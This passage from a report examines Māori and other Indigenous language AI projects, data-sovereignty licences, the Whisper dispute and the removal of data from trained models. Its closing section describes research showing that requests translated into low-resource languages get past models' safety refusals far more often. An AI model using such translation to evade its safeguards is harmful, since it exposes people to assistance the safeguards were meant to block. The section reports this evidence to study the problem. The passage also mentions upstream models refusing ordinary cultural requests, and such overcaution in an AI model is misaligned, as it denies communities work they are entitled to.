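*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes a harder project, an attempt to adapt text models to answer questions in Māori. The university ran the project itself, with money from the same ministry that funds Te Hiku.

The team's main difficulty was finding good Māori text. It collected 2,009 sentences from a Google dataset, Māori Wikipedia articles, government documents, university theses, old newspapers, parliamentary debates and a Māori Bible. The Māori portion of a large public web collection was poor, and much of it was not in Māori. The list of sources still has a placeholder for the Bible's origin. Under Te Mana Raraunga's principles, that origin should be recorded, so even a team committed to Māori data sovereignty can find it hard to document a few dozen files.

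Plain text in Māori was easier to find than questions paired with good answers. No high-quality set of these existed, so the team used Google Translate to translate about 30 percent of Alpaca, an English collection of prompts and answers. A native speaker judged machine translations of this kind to be poor. The team made more examples from theses by treating one sentence as the prompt and the next as its answer. The chat models therefore learned a good deal of their Māori from Google Translate, and learned how an assistant replies from an English dataset.

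The team tried more than a dozen upstream models, and they failed in several ways:

- T5, whose developers had trained it on English alone, could not write macrons, the bars that mark long vowels. It produced "tngata" for *tāngata* (people) because its tokenizer had no way to represent the letter ā. A multilingual version of the same model, mT5, kept the macrons and could even restore missing ones.
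- GPT-2 XL, after fine-tuning on the Google sentences, continued a Māori sentence with a loop of half-repeated phrases.
- Llama 2 began an answer about the benefits of school and then repeated the word *momo* (kind) over and over. Asked about the Treaty of Waitangi, it gave the correct year but named the parties as the governments of India and Asia.
- InternLM2 translated questions instead of answering them. Asked for a prayer to open a meeting, it replied "send us a prayer for the general meeting".
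- Gemma 2B, asked in Māori what time the sun comes up, replied in English with a question about whether people in Hamilton can see a kiwi with the naked eye.

The team suspects that continued pretraining erased much of InternLM2's ability to reason. The translation pairs in its fine-tuning data probably also hurt the model, because they taught it to answer a Māori sentence with an English one. The team fine-tuned two copies of Gemma, one after continued pretraining and one without it. Neither was useful. Asked about the Treaty, one dated it to 1849 and the other repeated the question in Māori.

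These models were small, and the newest dates from mid-2024, so their failures don't show the limits of what a community could do with a current open-weight model. An *IEEE Spectrum* article (2026), reposted by Telkom University, reports that the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity already answer fluently in the standard Māori of schools and national television. Their developers took the text for this from Māori communities and academics without permission.

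The Waikato report's closing summary warns that "ChatGPT reo" (*reo* means language), its term for output that is structurally valid but culturally inauthentic, could displace the way Māori people write. The body of the report gives no worked example of this. The nearest evidence is a classifier the team trained to distinguish authentic from machine-translated Māori, which was right about 98 percent of the time. But the machine-translated examples came from Alpaca, which includes questions about topics such as algorithms, while the authentic example the report prints is a formal greeting. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish topics rather than styles. It also tended to label any short sentence as machine-translated.

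The summary's percentages also need to be read with care. It reports 96 percent accuracy on Māori for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but the only matching figure in the body is a 0.961 probability that one recording was in Māori, which measures how confidently Whisper identified the language. The summary also reports made-up content in 38 percent of outputs from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the printed tests used the 7-billion version. The individual outputs are better evidence than these percentages.

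#### The turn to retrieval

After these results, the team stopped training and tried retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software splits a document into chunks and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. When a user asks a question, the software finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The team used two Māori documents, one of them about voyaging in double-hulled canoes. It told the models to answer only in Māori and to say when the text didn't contain the answer.

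Most of the models still did badly. Llama 3 and Phi-3 often replied that they didn't know, and sometimes repeated themselves or produced nonsense. When asked the purpose of a *korowai* (a cloak), Llama 3.1 replied "He tiakareti" (chocolate). The team found only the 12-billion-parameter NeMo model's answers reasonable, but one of the three it printed is hard to call reasonable. When asked why teachers once held lessons in the dark, NeMo gave an answer about translation, while the expected answer was to help students concentrate.

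Part of the problem may have been the embedding model the team used, rather than the chat models. It was built for more common languages and its vocabulary doesn't seem to include Māori, so the software may often have pasted in the wrong passage. The team plans to build Māori embeddings, which is a smaller job than training a chat model.

A clear advantage of retrieval over training is that a community can remove material without retraining the model. If a family withdraws a story, the archivist deletes the document and the system can no longer look it up. But retrieval doesn't change the upstream model's behavior. A model that refuses to explain how to prepare a bird for a feast may still refuse when the system retrieves the tribe's own recipe.

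### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

Te Taka Keegan, a professor at Waikato, and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a text-to-speech system for Māori. Te Hiku already had a good synthetic voice, but it spoke with a northern accent. The project's abstract, University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, asks what the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto could do if they wanted a distinctive voice of their own.

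The data came from one consenting speaker, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. She read passages from books for four and a half hours, then read sentences and rare words chosen by Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguist. The cleaned recordings came to 7 hours and 45 minutes. Developers usually want hundreds of hours, so to reduce what the model had to learn, Keegan and Eng converted the text into phonemes, symbols for the sounds themselves, before training. They used an open-source tool and improved its draft Māori rules. Vowel length matters a great deal in Māori, since *keke* means cake and *kēkē* means armpit. They compared three open-source systems and chose Piper, which gave the best results and can run offline.

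The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78 percent. In a listening test, 68 fluent speakers correctly told human clips from synthetic ones 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, who know her voice well, so strangers might have done worse.

In September 2025 the university announced that the voice would soon be ready for use (*A voice for the future*, University of Waikato, 2025). In May 2026 Keegan still had not released it, because he had yet to settle who should own it. Under ordinary intellectual property law the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan told *IEEE Spectrum* that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, as a treasure passed down through her ancestors that she protects for her grandchildren. He thinks Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, should be its guardians instead of the university,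 and he was discussing this with them.

Google contributed some of the money, which went towards paying Katipa. Keegan says Google attached no conditions and claimed no ownership. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, gave a year of hosting and computing power, so the iwi may take on running costs along with the voice. Keegan told Te Ao Māori News (2026) that Māori language and knowledge are "too important to hand over".

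Delaying the release also has a downside, because children who could be hearing their own dialect from a school computer aren't hearing it yet. But the delay seems right because a real woman's voice is at stake. Keegan can release the voice at any time, but he can't take it back once people have copied it.

### First Languages AI Reality

Te Hiku's methods have spread beyond the Māori language. In *AI is helping bring Indigenous languages back from the brink* (Feakins, 2026), Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne computer scientist who used to work on Amazon's Alexa, says there was "no technical roadmap" until he met the Māori developers in 2019. He and Caroline Running Wolf, who is Crow, founded First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), which builds speech recognition for Indigenous languages. *Prospects and pitfalls in using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Algonquian revitalization* (Running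 Wolf and Running Wolf, 2024) lists two other founders, the Navajo and Little Shell machine learning scientist Shawn Tsosie and the linguist Conor Quinn.

FLAIR's founders are Indigenous technologists, but they mostly work with nations other than their own. In October 2026 the project was based at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia and working with four communities: the Gwich'in in Canada's Northwest Territories, the Kwakwaka'wakw on Vancouver Island, the Makah in Washington State and the Yawanawá in the Brazilian Amazon. All four approached FLAIR first, and Michael Running Wolf told Feakins that the project does not recruit.

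FLAIR first helps to write a language course, led by community members and Indigenous language experts, and only then collects data. The community curates recordings with matching text, and the engineers train a model on them. This order is sensible because the community still has a course to teach from if the model never works. The team also designed a recording app, which *Reclaiming Indigenous Voices* presents as a way around the shortage of ethically obtained speech data.

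Most of these language communities have too few fluent speakers to run a ten-day campaign like Te Hiku's. Feakins reports that the Kwakwaka'wakw numbered around 3,600 in 2016 and that only a few percent were fluent in Kwak'wala, perhaps a hundred people. Some communities have five speakers left, or none. A new speech recogniser normally needs hundreds of hours of audio. FLAIR's main research aim is to cut that requirement drastically, according to *First Languages AI Reality*, a page from Mila, the Montréal AI institute that has supported the project. SFU News still described automatic transcription as something for the future, so FLAIR has yet to show that its method works as well as Te Hiku's.

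Kwak'wala has an unusual amount of written material. Between 1898 and 1931, the Tlingit-English ethnologist George Hunt and the anthropologist Franz Boas compiled about 8,500 pages on the language and its speakers. Columbia University in New York held the manuscripts for a century and didn't pay to scan them until 2023. Daisy Rosenblum, a linguist at the University of British Columbia, works on them with Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator and Hunt's great-great-granddaughter. Rosenblum estimates that a useful language model needs about 7,000 machine-readable pages. Ordinary text-recognition software can't produce them because it misreads Boas's special characters. It may, for example, read his sign for a glottal stop as a dollar sign.

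Even a perfect scan would leave the question of consent, because Kwak'wala stories are passed down through particular families, who may not want them used as training data. Seven thousand pages is also very little text. At 300 words a page, it comes to about two million words, which is enough to help a speech recogniser choose between similar-sounding words but hardly enough to teach a chat model to converse.

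FLAIR plans to release its tools and what it learns as open source, so that other communities can use them for free. A community can share a training method while keeping its recordings to itself. That separation is harder to maintain once a developer publishes a trained speech recogniser, because the model's weights are derived from the recordings.

### The Sámi alternative

Sámi language technologists in Norway have done most of their work without an upstream model. For 20 years, a team at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, has built spelling and grammar tools from rules. Linguists describe how each kind of word inflects and how words combine, and the software applies those descriptions to a text. In *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning*, Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues present this approach as an alternative for Indigenous languages generally. Translators,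 teachers and software companies widely use the team's tools, and open licences let anybody build on them.

The makers of a rule-based tool can correct its errors more directly than Te Hiku's engineers can correct their model's. If a spelling checker rejects a correct dialect form, a linguist can find the rule responsible and change it. Te Hiku's team could only guess that English audio had caused the "wh" fault, then change the mix of data and train again. But writing rules takes years of expert work, and the rules can't be used to hold a conversation or transcribe a tape.

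The same community also has corpora, or collections of written Sámi, that would be valuable to anyone training a large model. It has good reasons to hand them over. People will use commercial assistants whatever linguists advise, and an assistant trained on little good Sámi will write bad Sámi. The Sámi Parliament also wants Norwegian models that reflect Sámi realities, and these can't be built without Sámi text.

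The first objection is that an author who let linguists test a spelling checker on a novel did not thereby consent to a company training a chatbot on it. Moshagen and colleagues judge language projects against the CARE principles and find that existing software and data licences fall short. The licences the team uses for its tools may therefore be unsuitable for its corpora.

Another objection is that large models can fill a small written language with errors. English has so much genuine text that machine-made errors are a small part of it, but a few thousand bad pages could be a large share of everything online in Sámi, and the next model would train on them. Something similar has already happened in North America. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (First Peoples' Cultural Council, Endangered Languages Project and Pine, 2026) describes vocabulary books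 sold on sites such as Amazon that were full of false information and attributed to authors who don't exist. It also reports that US emergency services sent speakers of Alaska Native languages unintelligible disaster information, apparently translated by AI.

In *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, Pirinen and Wiechetek tested large language models as grammar correctors for North Sámi. They stress that the language has a smaller digital presence than English and a different background of literacy. Errors are especially harmful in a grammar checker because people consult it when they are unsure, and a learner with few fluent speakers nearby may have nobody to point out its mistakes.

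### What the projects have in common

| Project | Who governs it | Data | Starting point | Result | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku recogniser | Station belonging to five iwi | Over 300 hours from a public campaign, later 5,000 hours in all | Mozilla's model, then NVIDIA's toolkit | About 92 percent accuracy in Māori | The public, through Te Hiku's services; data only for Māori benefit |
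| Waikato chat models | University | Scarce Māori text and machine translation | GPT-2 XL, Llama 2, Gemma and others | Mostly unusable answers | Testers; the team's data-conversion software is public |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | University, in talks with three iwi | 7 hours 45 minutes from one speaker | Piper | 6.78 percent word error rate | Unreleased as of May 2026 |
| FLAIR | Indigenous founders, working with four communities | Recordings that each community curates | A method for training with less audio | Still in development | Tools open to all |
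| Sámi language tools | University team with native-speaking developers | Linguists' rules, checked against texts | None | Wide use by translators and teachers | Anybody, under open licences |

The people who built these projects disagree about openness, partly because their situations differ. An open spelling checker reveals little beyond the grammar of the language, and the Sámi team wants software companies to include it in their products. A synthetic voice, by contrast, can be used to impersonate the woman who recorded it. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors note that communities fear someone will imitate members who have died.

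They also want stricter rules for companies than most of these projects apply to themselves. They say community collaborators should own the data and models entirely, and nobody should release either as open source without clear consent from a community language authority. They also want consent to continue throughout the project, with a new decision before deployment. Te Hiku comes closest to meeting these rules because the tribes own the organisation that holds its data and models. The Waikato voice will also come close if the iwi accept it.

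Meta's work on speech in over a thousand languages shows what happens without such rules. According to Pine and the two organisations, Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings it had scraped, apparently against the hosting site's terms. It released the models without the speakers' knowledge. The Waikato team tested a speech recogniser from the same Meta project on Māori and found that it dropped the macrons when transcribing short clips and garbled a long one. A community that wants to respect other communities' data has to ask where a speech model it builds on came from, just as it would with a chat model.

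### Why speech tools are the easier case

A speech recogniser leaves little room for its developers' values because it transcribes what the speaker has decided to say, such as an elder's description of how to prepare a bird. Developers do choose which recordings to leave out and whose dialect counts as correct, and the "wh" dispute was about dialect. But a fluent speaker can check the transcript against the recording. Text-to-speech is similar in that somebody else writes the words, and most of the risk comes from who controls the voice.

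A chat model generates its own wording, and its answers include what to say about mourning, whether to recommend a doctor or a healer, and when to refuse. There is no recording to check those answers against, and two elders might disagree about which answer is right. Te Hiku's method of putting language specialists and engineers in one room would still help, but the specialists would have to judge advice and manners as well as spelling, across far more situations than anybody could test.

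None of the communities described here has yet put its own general chat model into regular use. The Waikato models came closest in design, but their output was too incoherent to judge whose values they held. Work on the Guarani Mbya writing assistant stopped when the community objected. Smaller attempts have begun. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) describes Portage, a platform for schoolteachers that draws on cultural knowledge and is designed to run locally. Participants in a Mila training programme built it and pitched it in July 2026, so it has no track record yet.

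The gap has technical as well as political causes. A speech recogniser can become useful with a few hundred hours of speech and a narrow task, while a chat model needs broad knowledge that only a large upstream model can supply. Pine and the two organisations warn that, for almost every AI technology, no Indigenous language can currently reach the quality available in English, and that companies giving demonstrations in English often fail to mention this. The commercial assistants show that Māori is better placed than most Indigenous languages, but Māori communities do not own those assistants.

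Keegan wants to close the gap with separate language models for separate iwi. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that Maniapoto and Tūhoe would each own a model trained on their own people's speech, and that there would be no single model for all Māori. This makes political sense because iwi and hapū hold authority over knowledge, but it divides a supply of text that was already too small for the Waikato experiments. The iwi could get around this by sharing one upstream model and each keeping a LoRA adapter for its own dialect and knowledge. They would then have to agree on the upstream model, and all of them would start with the refusals that its company trained into it.

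## Can licences and local hosting keep control in the community's hands?

Te Hiku Media promised the people who read phrases for its speech recogniser that they would still own their recordings. That promise binds the station, but not anyone else who later obtains the recordings or a model trained on them. The station wrote its own licence to bind other users, and groups in Africa have since written theirs.

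### The Kaitiakitanga licence

The licence takes its name from kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku Media (2022) describes itself as a caretaker of its data rather than the owner, and commits to returning any benefit to the data's source.

The station has a separate version of the licence for each of its tools, and the versions differ on who becomes the guardian of a recording. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the online transcription service, the station remains guardian of the service and uploaders remain guardians of their recordings. A tribal archive that uploads its interviews, for example, keeps its authority over them and decides which colleagues may see them. In the station's pronunciation app, Rongo, a learner's recordings stay on the phone unless the learner chooses to share them. If the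 learner does, Te Hiku Media becomes the recordings' guardian and also receives the scores its model gave the learner. It may use the recordings and scores to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, provided the purpose fits tikanga (Māori custom) and helps the language.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the programming interface that lets other software use the station's speech tools. It extends guardianship to both the data and "the models derived from the data". The data sovereignty frameworks leave some doubt about whether weights count as data, but that doubt doesn't matter for anyone who accepts this licence, because it names models explicitly.

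Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that the interface licence prohibits using the tools for surveillance or tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and any use inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. The transcription service has a similar ban on building Māori datasets and language models. Without that ban, a company could run thousands of hours of audio through the recogniser and train a rival model on the transcripts.

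Te Hiku Media doesn't release its Māori data openly and decides each request under tikanga. Developers who want the interface must first sign a legally binding agreement. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), the station explains that its small team cannot answer everybody, so it gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. Organisations also need the station's approval to reuse the licence text. A New Zealand government design lab has that approval and uses the licence by default for cultural content. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, staff embed the licence wording in each image, report or video so that the conditions stay with it.

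The licence leaves a great deal to the station's judgement. The phrase "inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles" could cover many things, and the station reserves the right to change the licence as it sees fit. A company's lawyers would dislike both features, but the features suit a community that can't predict what developers will want from its recordings next year. Contributors do have to trust the station, though they can complain to the five iwi that own it.

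### Two African licences

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) uses a fixed rule instead of case-by-case judgement. Its lead designers are the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino. *NOODL*, a web page by CIPIT, the Kenyan law centre that helped write the licence, dates its launch to September 2024. Like many open licences, NOODL requires users to credit contributors and to release whatever they build from the data under the same terms, a condition called share-alike.

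NOODL then adds obligations that depend on the user's country. Tarkowski (2026) explains in *NOODL* that users in countries the World Bank does not class as high-income need only meet the basic terms. Users in high-income countries must also deliver a benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, which could be money, access to computers, training or a part in building the system. CIPIT adds that users in developing countries must keep the data within developing countries.

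Tarkowski points out an odd result of sorting users by national income. The World Bank does not classify China as a high-income country, so a large AI company in Shenzhen would owe nothing while a small university in Lisbon would have to negotiate. The legal definitions also fit people better than firms. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* defines a data recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, which is hard to apply to a company with offices on three continents.

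By April 2026 NOODL covered one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. The people who made the recordings chose the licence themselves, in workshops led by Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University. This is good evidence that contributors can take part in licensing decisions, but it does not yet show that a company in a rich country will pay.

Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (*The Esethu Framework*, 2025) developed the Esethu licence at the South African company Lelapa AI, with the transcription firm Way With Words, for ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight readers. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial work under a standard Creative Commons share-alike licence. Commercial users need a separate agreement, and all except African companies pay a fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in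 an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must fund new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages.

Rajab and colleagues project that this reinvestment could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. Their stated assumptions don't produce that figure. Monthly income starts at 1 percent of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20 percent a quarter, so a year's income would be:

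3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16 percent of the original cost

At the original price, that would buy less than two more hours of speech, so the projection must depend on something else, such as many more paying customers. The company says it paid the readers fairly, but the licence gives isiXhosa speakers less control than the word "community" suggests. Its published clauses give them no vote on who may use the recordings.

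### What a licence can't reach

A licence permits something that would otherwise infringe a legal right, so its issuer must hold that right. Local Contexts, an organisation that helps Indigenous communities manage their heritage, ran into this problem early with the Traditional Knowledge licences it began designing in 2008, inspired by Creative Commons. Its *TK Licenses* reports that partner communities were most concerned about heritage material in which they did not hold the copyright, so they could not license it.

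Local Contexts also offers labels, digital tags that state a community's conditions for using an item. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached them to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai reports that the labels have no legal force but help museums and researchers who want to behave well.

New Zealand law does little to fill the gap. Kukutai wrote in 2024 that the country had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act did not recognise collective privacy. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, had recommended changes in its Wai 262 report, and TKRI (2024), a research institute at the University of Waikato, still considered reform of intellectual property law necessary. In October 2025 the data arm of the national iwi leaders' group published a framework for Māori data in AI and urged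 government agencies to adopt it, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), but it could not require them to do so.

A signed contract avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on copyright alone. Te Hiku's interface agreement is therefore stronger than a notice attached to a file, but like any contract, it binds only the people who sign it.

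### The upstream developer's terms

A community that publishes an adapted model has to comply with the upstream developer's licence as well as its own. The table compares Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that many model developers use, with Google's 2025 terms for Gemma 3 and Meta's 2024 terms for Llama 3.1. Developers change their terms between releases, so a community has to read the terms for the exact version it downloads.

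| Upstream terms | What the community must pass on | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | A copy of the licence, existing credits, and a notice on changed files | Its own terms for its changes or for the whole adapted model |
| Gemma 3 | A copy of the terms, a notice on changed files, and Google's list of prohibited uses as a binding condition | Its own terms, if they are compatible with Google's |
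| Llama 3.1 | A copy of the licence, a "Built with Llama" notice, and a model name that begins with "Llama" | Its own terms for its changes, which it owns, if they are compatible with Meta's |

None of these licences requires a community to hand over its training data, and Apache 2.0 gives the community the most freedom. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes a recent model released under Apache 2.0. The model, Carbon-X, works with DNA sequences, and its developers built it on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

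The company terms are more intrusive. A tribe that adapts Llama 3.1 can't publish the result under a name entirely in its own language. Meta's use policy for that model also prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine. A model that recommends a traditional healer's remedies might breach that rule, depending on whether the healer needs a licence and whether a chatbot can practise medicine. Meta and Google can end the licence of a user who breaks their terms, and the user must then delete the model.

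A community can attach its own conditions to a LoRA adapter, such as a rule that people use it only for Māori benefit, but those conditions don't restrict the upstream weights, which anyone can still download. Community licences can also conflict with each other. If a developer merges a NOODL dataset with an Esethu one, each licence's share-alike clause requires the merged dataset to carry that same licence, so the developer can't comply with both without special permission.

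It is less clear whether share-alike applies to a model trained on the data. Rajab and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's multilingual speech model on the isiXhosa recordings and published the results. If the trained weights count as built from the recordings, the share-alike clause applies to them in addition to whatever terms Meta set. If they don't, a company could take the models without paying the fee. A community that cares about this should name models in its licence, as Te Hiku did.

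### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released its Whisper speech recogniser in September 2022, after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. This was 0.2 percent of the training data, but over four times the amount of Māori speech Te Hiku had collected in its public campaign.

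Te Hiku's staff objected to Whisper in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, a post on the blog of Papa Reo, their language programme (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledged that a single model able to transcribe many languages was ground-breaking. Their main questions, as Willison (2023) quotes them, were where such developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make a derived work and then open-source it. The last question concerns a harm that a closed product would not cause in the same way, because OpenAI published the weights and so passed on to everyone a permission that, in the staff's view, it had never received.

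Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment. The company has not released the audio, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes Te Hiku's broadcasts.

The Kaitiakitanga licence doesn't help here unless OpenAI took material from a service whose terms it had accepted. Context described the rights in scraped data as a legal grey area in 2023, when visual artists had just sued three image-generation companies for copyright infringement. A win for those artists would help copyright holders, but many language communities hold no copyright. In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations. Michael Running Wolf told Context that this power ends at the reservation's border, and that companies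 have no duty to pay communities or share the data with them. Neither the Kaitiakitanga licence nor Whisper's use of Māori audio appears to have been tested in court or before a regulator.

### Taking material back out of a model

On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, a user called mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without the Māori data and releasing it again. Another user replied in the same discussion, *Māori language governance & removal*, that only OpenAI could do this, because no one else had the training data.

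He suggested blocking the output instead. Whisper begins each transcript with a token that identifies the language. If a developer sets the probability of the Māori token to zero, the model never chooses Māori as the language of a transcript. The block doesn't change the weights, which were trained on the Māori recordings, and it works only on copies whose users switch it on. It would also make Whisper useless for transcribing Māori, which is the opposite of what a language organisation usually wants. A user called mahelona answered that the aim was to learn what data OpenAI had used and how it got them.

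Withdrawing recordings from a model that has already been trained on them is hard. If a family withdraws its recordings, complete removal means producing a model equivalent to one trained in the same way on the remaining data. Retraining without the recordings achieves this by construction. Machine unlearning methods use less computation, editing the existing weights to approximate the same result. But a model that no longer recites a story may still be influenced by it in other ways. The direct way to check is to compare the model with one retrained without the story, which requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

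Before training, a community can prepare for families or clans to withdraw their texts later. One option is to train a separate adapter on each group's collection, so that the community can honour a withdrawal by deleting one small file. Each adapter then learns from less text, which is a real loss for a language that has little.

### Keeping hold of the data and the weights

When the law is this weak, physical and technical control matters more. The safest time to protect restricted knowledge is before training, when Leoni and colleagues remove unsuitable material and reserve closed knowledge for the people entitled to it.

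Training on local machines keeps recordings away from cloud companies. MIT Technology Review reported that Te Hiku bought its own computer for this at a 50 percent discount. Model size still limits who can train locally. Carbon-X, with 14.8 billion parameters, fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and AIthropology Lab notes that many laboratories can't afford even that. Owning the computer also doesn't make a community independent of its supplier. Yew and colleagues compare today's sellers of "sovereign" AI with the American and British oil companies that obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the last century. They recommend measuring how much technology a supplier transfers to the buyer. A useful test for a community is whether its staff could retrain the model if the supplier left.

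Gated access lets other people use data or models on conditions. Hugging Face lets a dataset's steward require access requests and monitor use, but someone who has downloaded the files can pass them on. An interface like Te Hiku's gives stronger protection because users receive transcripts without getting the weights, but they have to send their audio to the station. Rongo avoids this by running on the learner's phone. This protects the learner's recordings well, but a skilled user might be able to extract the model from the phone.

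Withholding a model altogether, as Keegan has done with the Waikato-Maniapoto voice, is the most reliable way to prevent copying. It may also keep the language from the people it belongs to. Te Hiku Media reports that 84 percent of the members of its iwi live outside the Far North, so most of them would be unable to use recordings kept only at the station. The station put its archive online for them, but scrapers can copy anything it puts on a public page.

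Retrieval gives the finest control because the texts stay in a store outside the weights, where an archivist can restrict or delete each one separately. In the earlier example of a story that only one clan may tell, and only in winter, the archivist could set the software to search that story only for clan members during winter. A separate adapter for the clan gives less precise control. The software could load the adapter only for clan members during winter, but nobody could restrict one story in it and leave the rest available without retraining the adapter.

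The store can also stay in the community's hands. Āhau, a Māori technology company that Kukutai describes, has built a platform for genealogies, which many Māori regard as sacred. Families encrypt their records on their own devices or on a computer that their kinship group controls, and the company keeps no copy. A community could connect a similar store to a language model, but it would have to run the model locally too, because a company hosting the model would receive every retrieved passage as part of the prompt. Even a locally run model can repeat the story in July with the store switched off if the upstream model learned it from an old anthropology book during pretraining.

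### The case for open release

Advocates of open licences were among NOODL's early critics, and some saw it as enclosing a commons. Open licences give permission in advance, so a teacher or a student in another country can start work without writing to anybody. Their standard terms are familiar and still apply if the organisation that made the dataset closes. Te Hiku's first recogniser started from Mozilla's open-source model. Its team now admits that it can't answer every request for access, a problem that open licences largely avoid. Funders of African datasets often require the CC0 licence, which gives up all rights, and communities that refuse may lose the money.

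The reply is that identical terms favour whoever has the most computing power. In Tarkowski's example, a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company download the same language dataset. The company can combine it with other data and launch a product before the researcher has found a processor to train on, and by then local developers may have no market left. Omino reports that the communities she works with are willing to share, but "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Okorie found that many people in African language technology used open licences without fully understanding them, so the popularity of these licences is weak evidence of consent. Tarkowski's analysis is sympathetic to NOODL, and the Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned the analysis, had supported the licence's development.

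Critics of openness are convincing about who profits, but less so when they argue that restrictions will change this. A restrictive licence first burdens honest users who read the terms, which companies scraping the web never do. Some companies do ask permission, however. Jones told Context that Te Hiku had turned down several that wanted to commercialise its data. It could refuse because it held recordings they couldn't easily get elsewhere. A community with a unique archive that it has kept offline can therefore bargain over access. A community whose texts are already widely available online gains much less from a restrictive licence, and might reasonably choose an open one so that its own people and small developers can at least share in the use.

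### Data commons

Most communities are too small to run a licensing office. One proposed answer is a data commons, in which several groups pool the work of managing data and set rules for access together. Speaking to Context in 2023, Michael Running Wolf suggested a similar arrangement, an Indigenous data cooperative that would pay communities for their data and speed up research.

The idea gained institutional support in autumn 2026. On 22 September, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, an American research centre that studies data governance, met in New York with Indigenous leaders, technologists, foundations and companies. AIthropology Lab reports that UNESCO, in its published conclusions, called for Indigenous peoples to have the power to make decisions from the earliest stages of design, through data commons. The GovLab's Open Data Policy Lab is running a six-month programme of online training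 and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects.

A commons could provide the staff that existing licences lack to answer requests, check how licensees use the data and pursue breaches. Tarkowski thinks NOODL can't work without such an institution. Pooling would also give a language with five remaining speakers more bargaining power than it has alone. But the New York meeting produced no binding rules, and nothing in the plan stops a company from scraping the data instead of asking for it. Microsoft helped convene the meeting, which is awkward because it also sells AI and would be one of the companies negotiating for access. The communities would be in a stronger position if they wrote the terms before inviting companies.

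## Does the original safety training work in the community's language?

A model keeps the refusals its original developer trained into it even when a community hosts it locally and licenses the data. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so before a community adapts a model, it needs to know how many of those refusals carry over to a language that barely appeared in the model's training data.

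Early chatbots' safety training worked in very few languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little digital text. Translation raised the share of requests that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent.

More recent open-weight models still show a large gap between languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested models from Alibaba, Google and Meta in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text and 43.9 percent in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Refusal rates in those six languages also depended heavily on the upstream model.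 Google's Gemma 2 9B refused 70.3 percent of harmful requests, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8 percent.

### The evidence from West Africa

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) introduces a benchmark for four languages spoken in Nigeria. Faruna gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model that newer models have since surpassed, 14 harmful requests per language. Gemini refused about 90 percent of the requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers and barely appears in language datasets.

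The direction of this result is believable, but its size isn't reliable. With 14 requests, one answer changes the rate by 7 percentage points. The English requests were blunt, while many in the other languages were framed as history, folklore or fiction, so the comparison mixes the effects of language and framing. Faruna also counted refusals with software that searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", which could record a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

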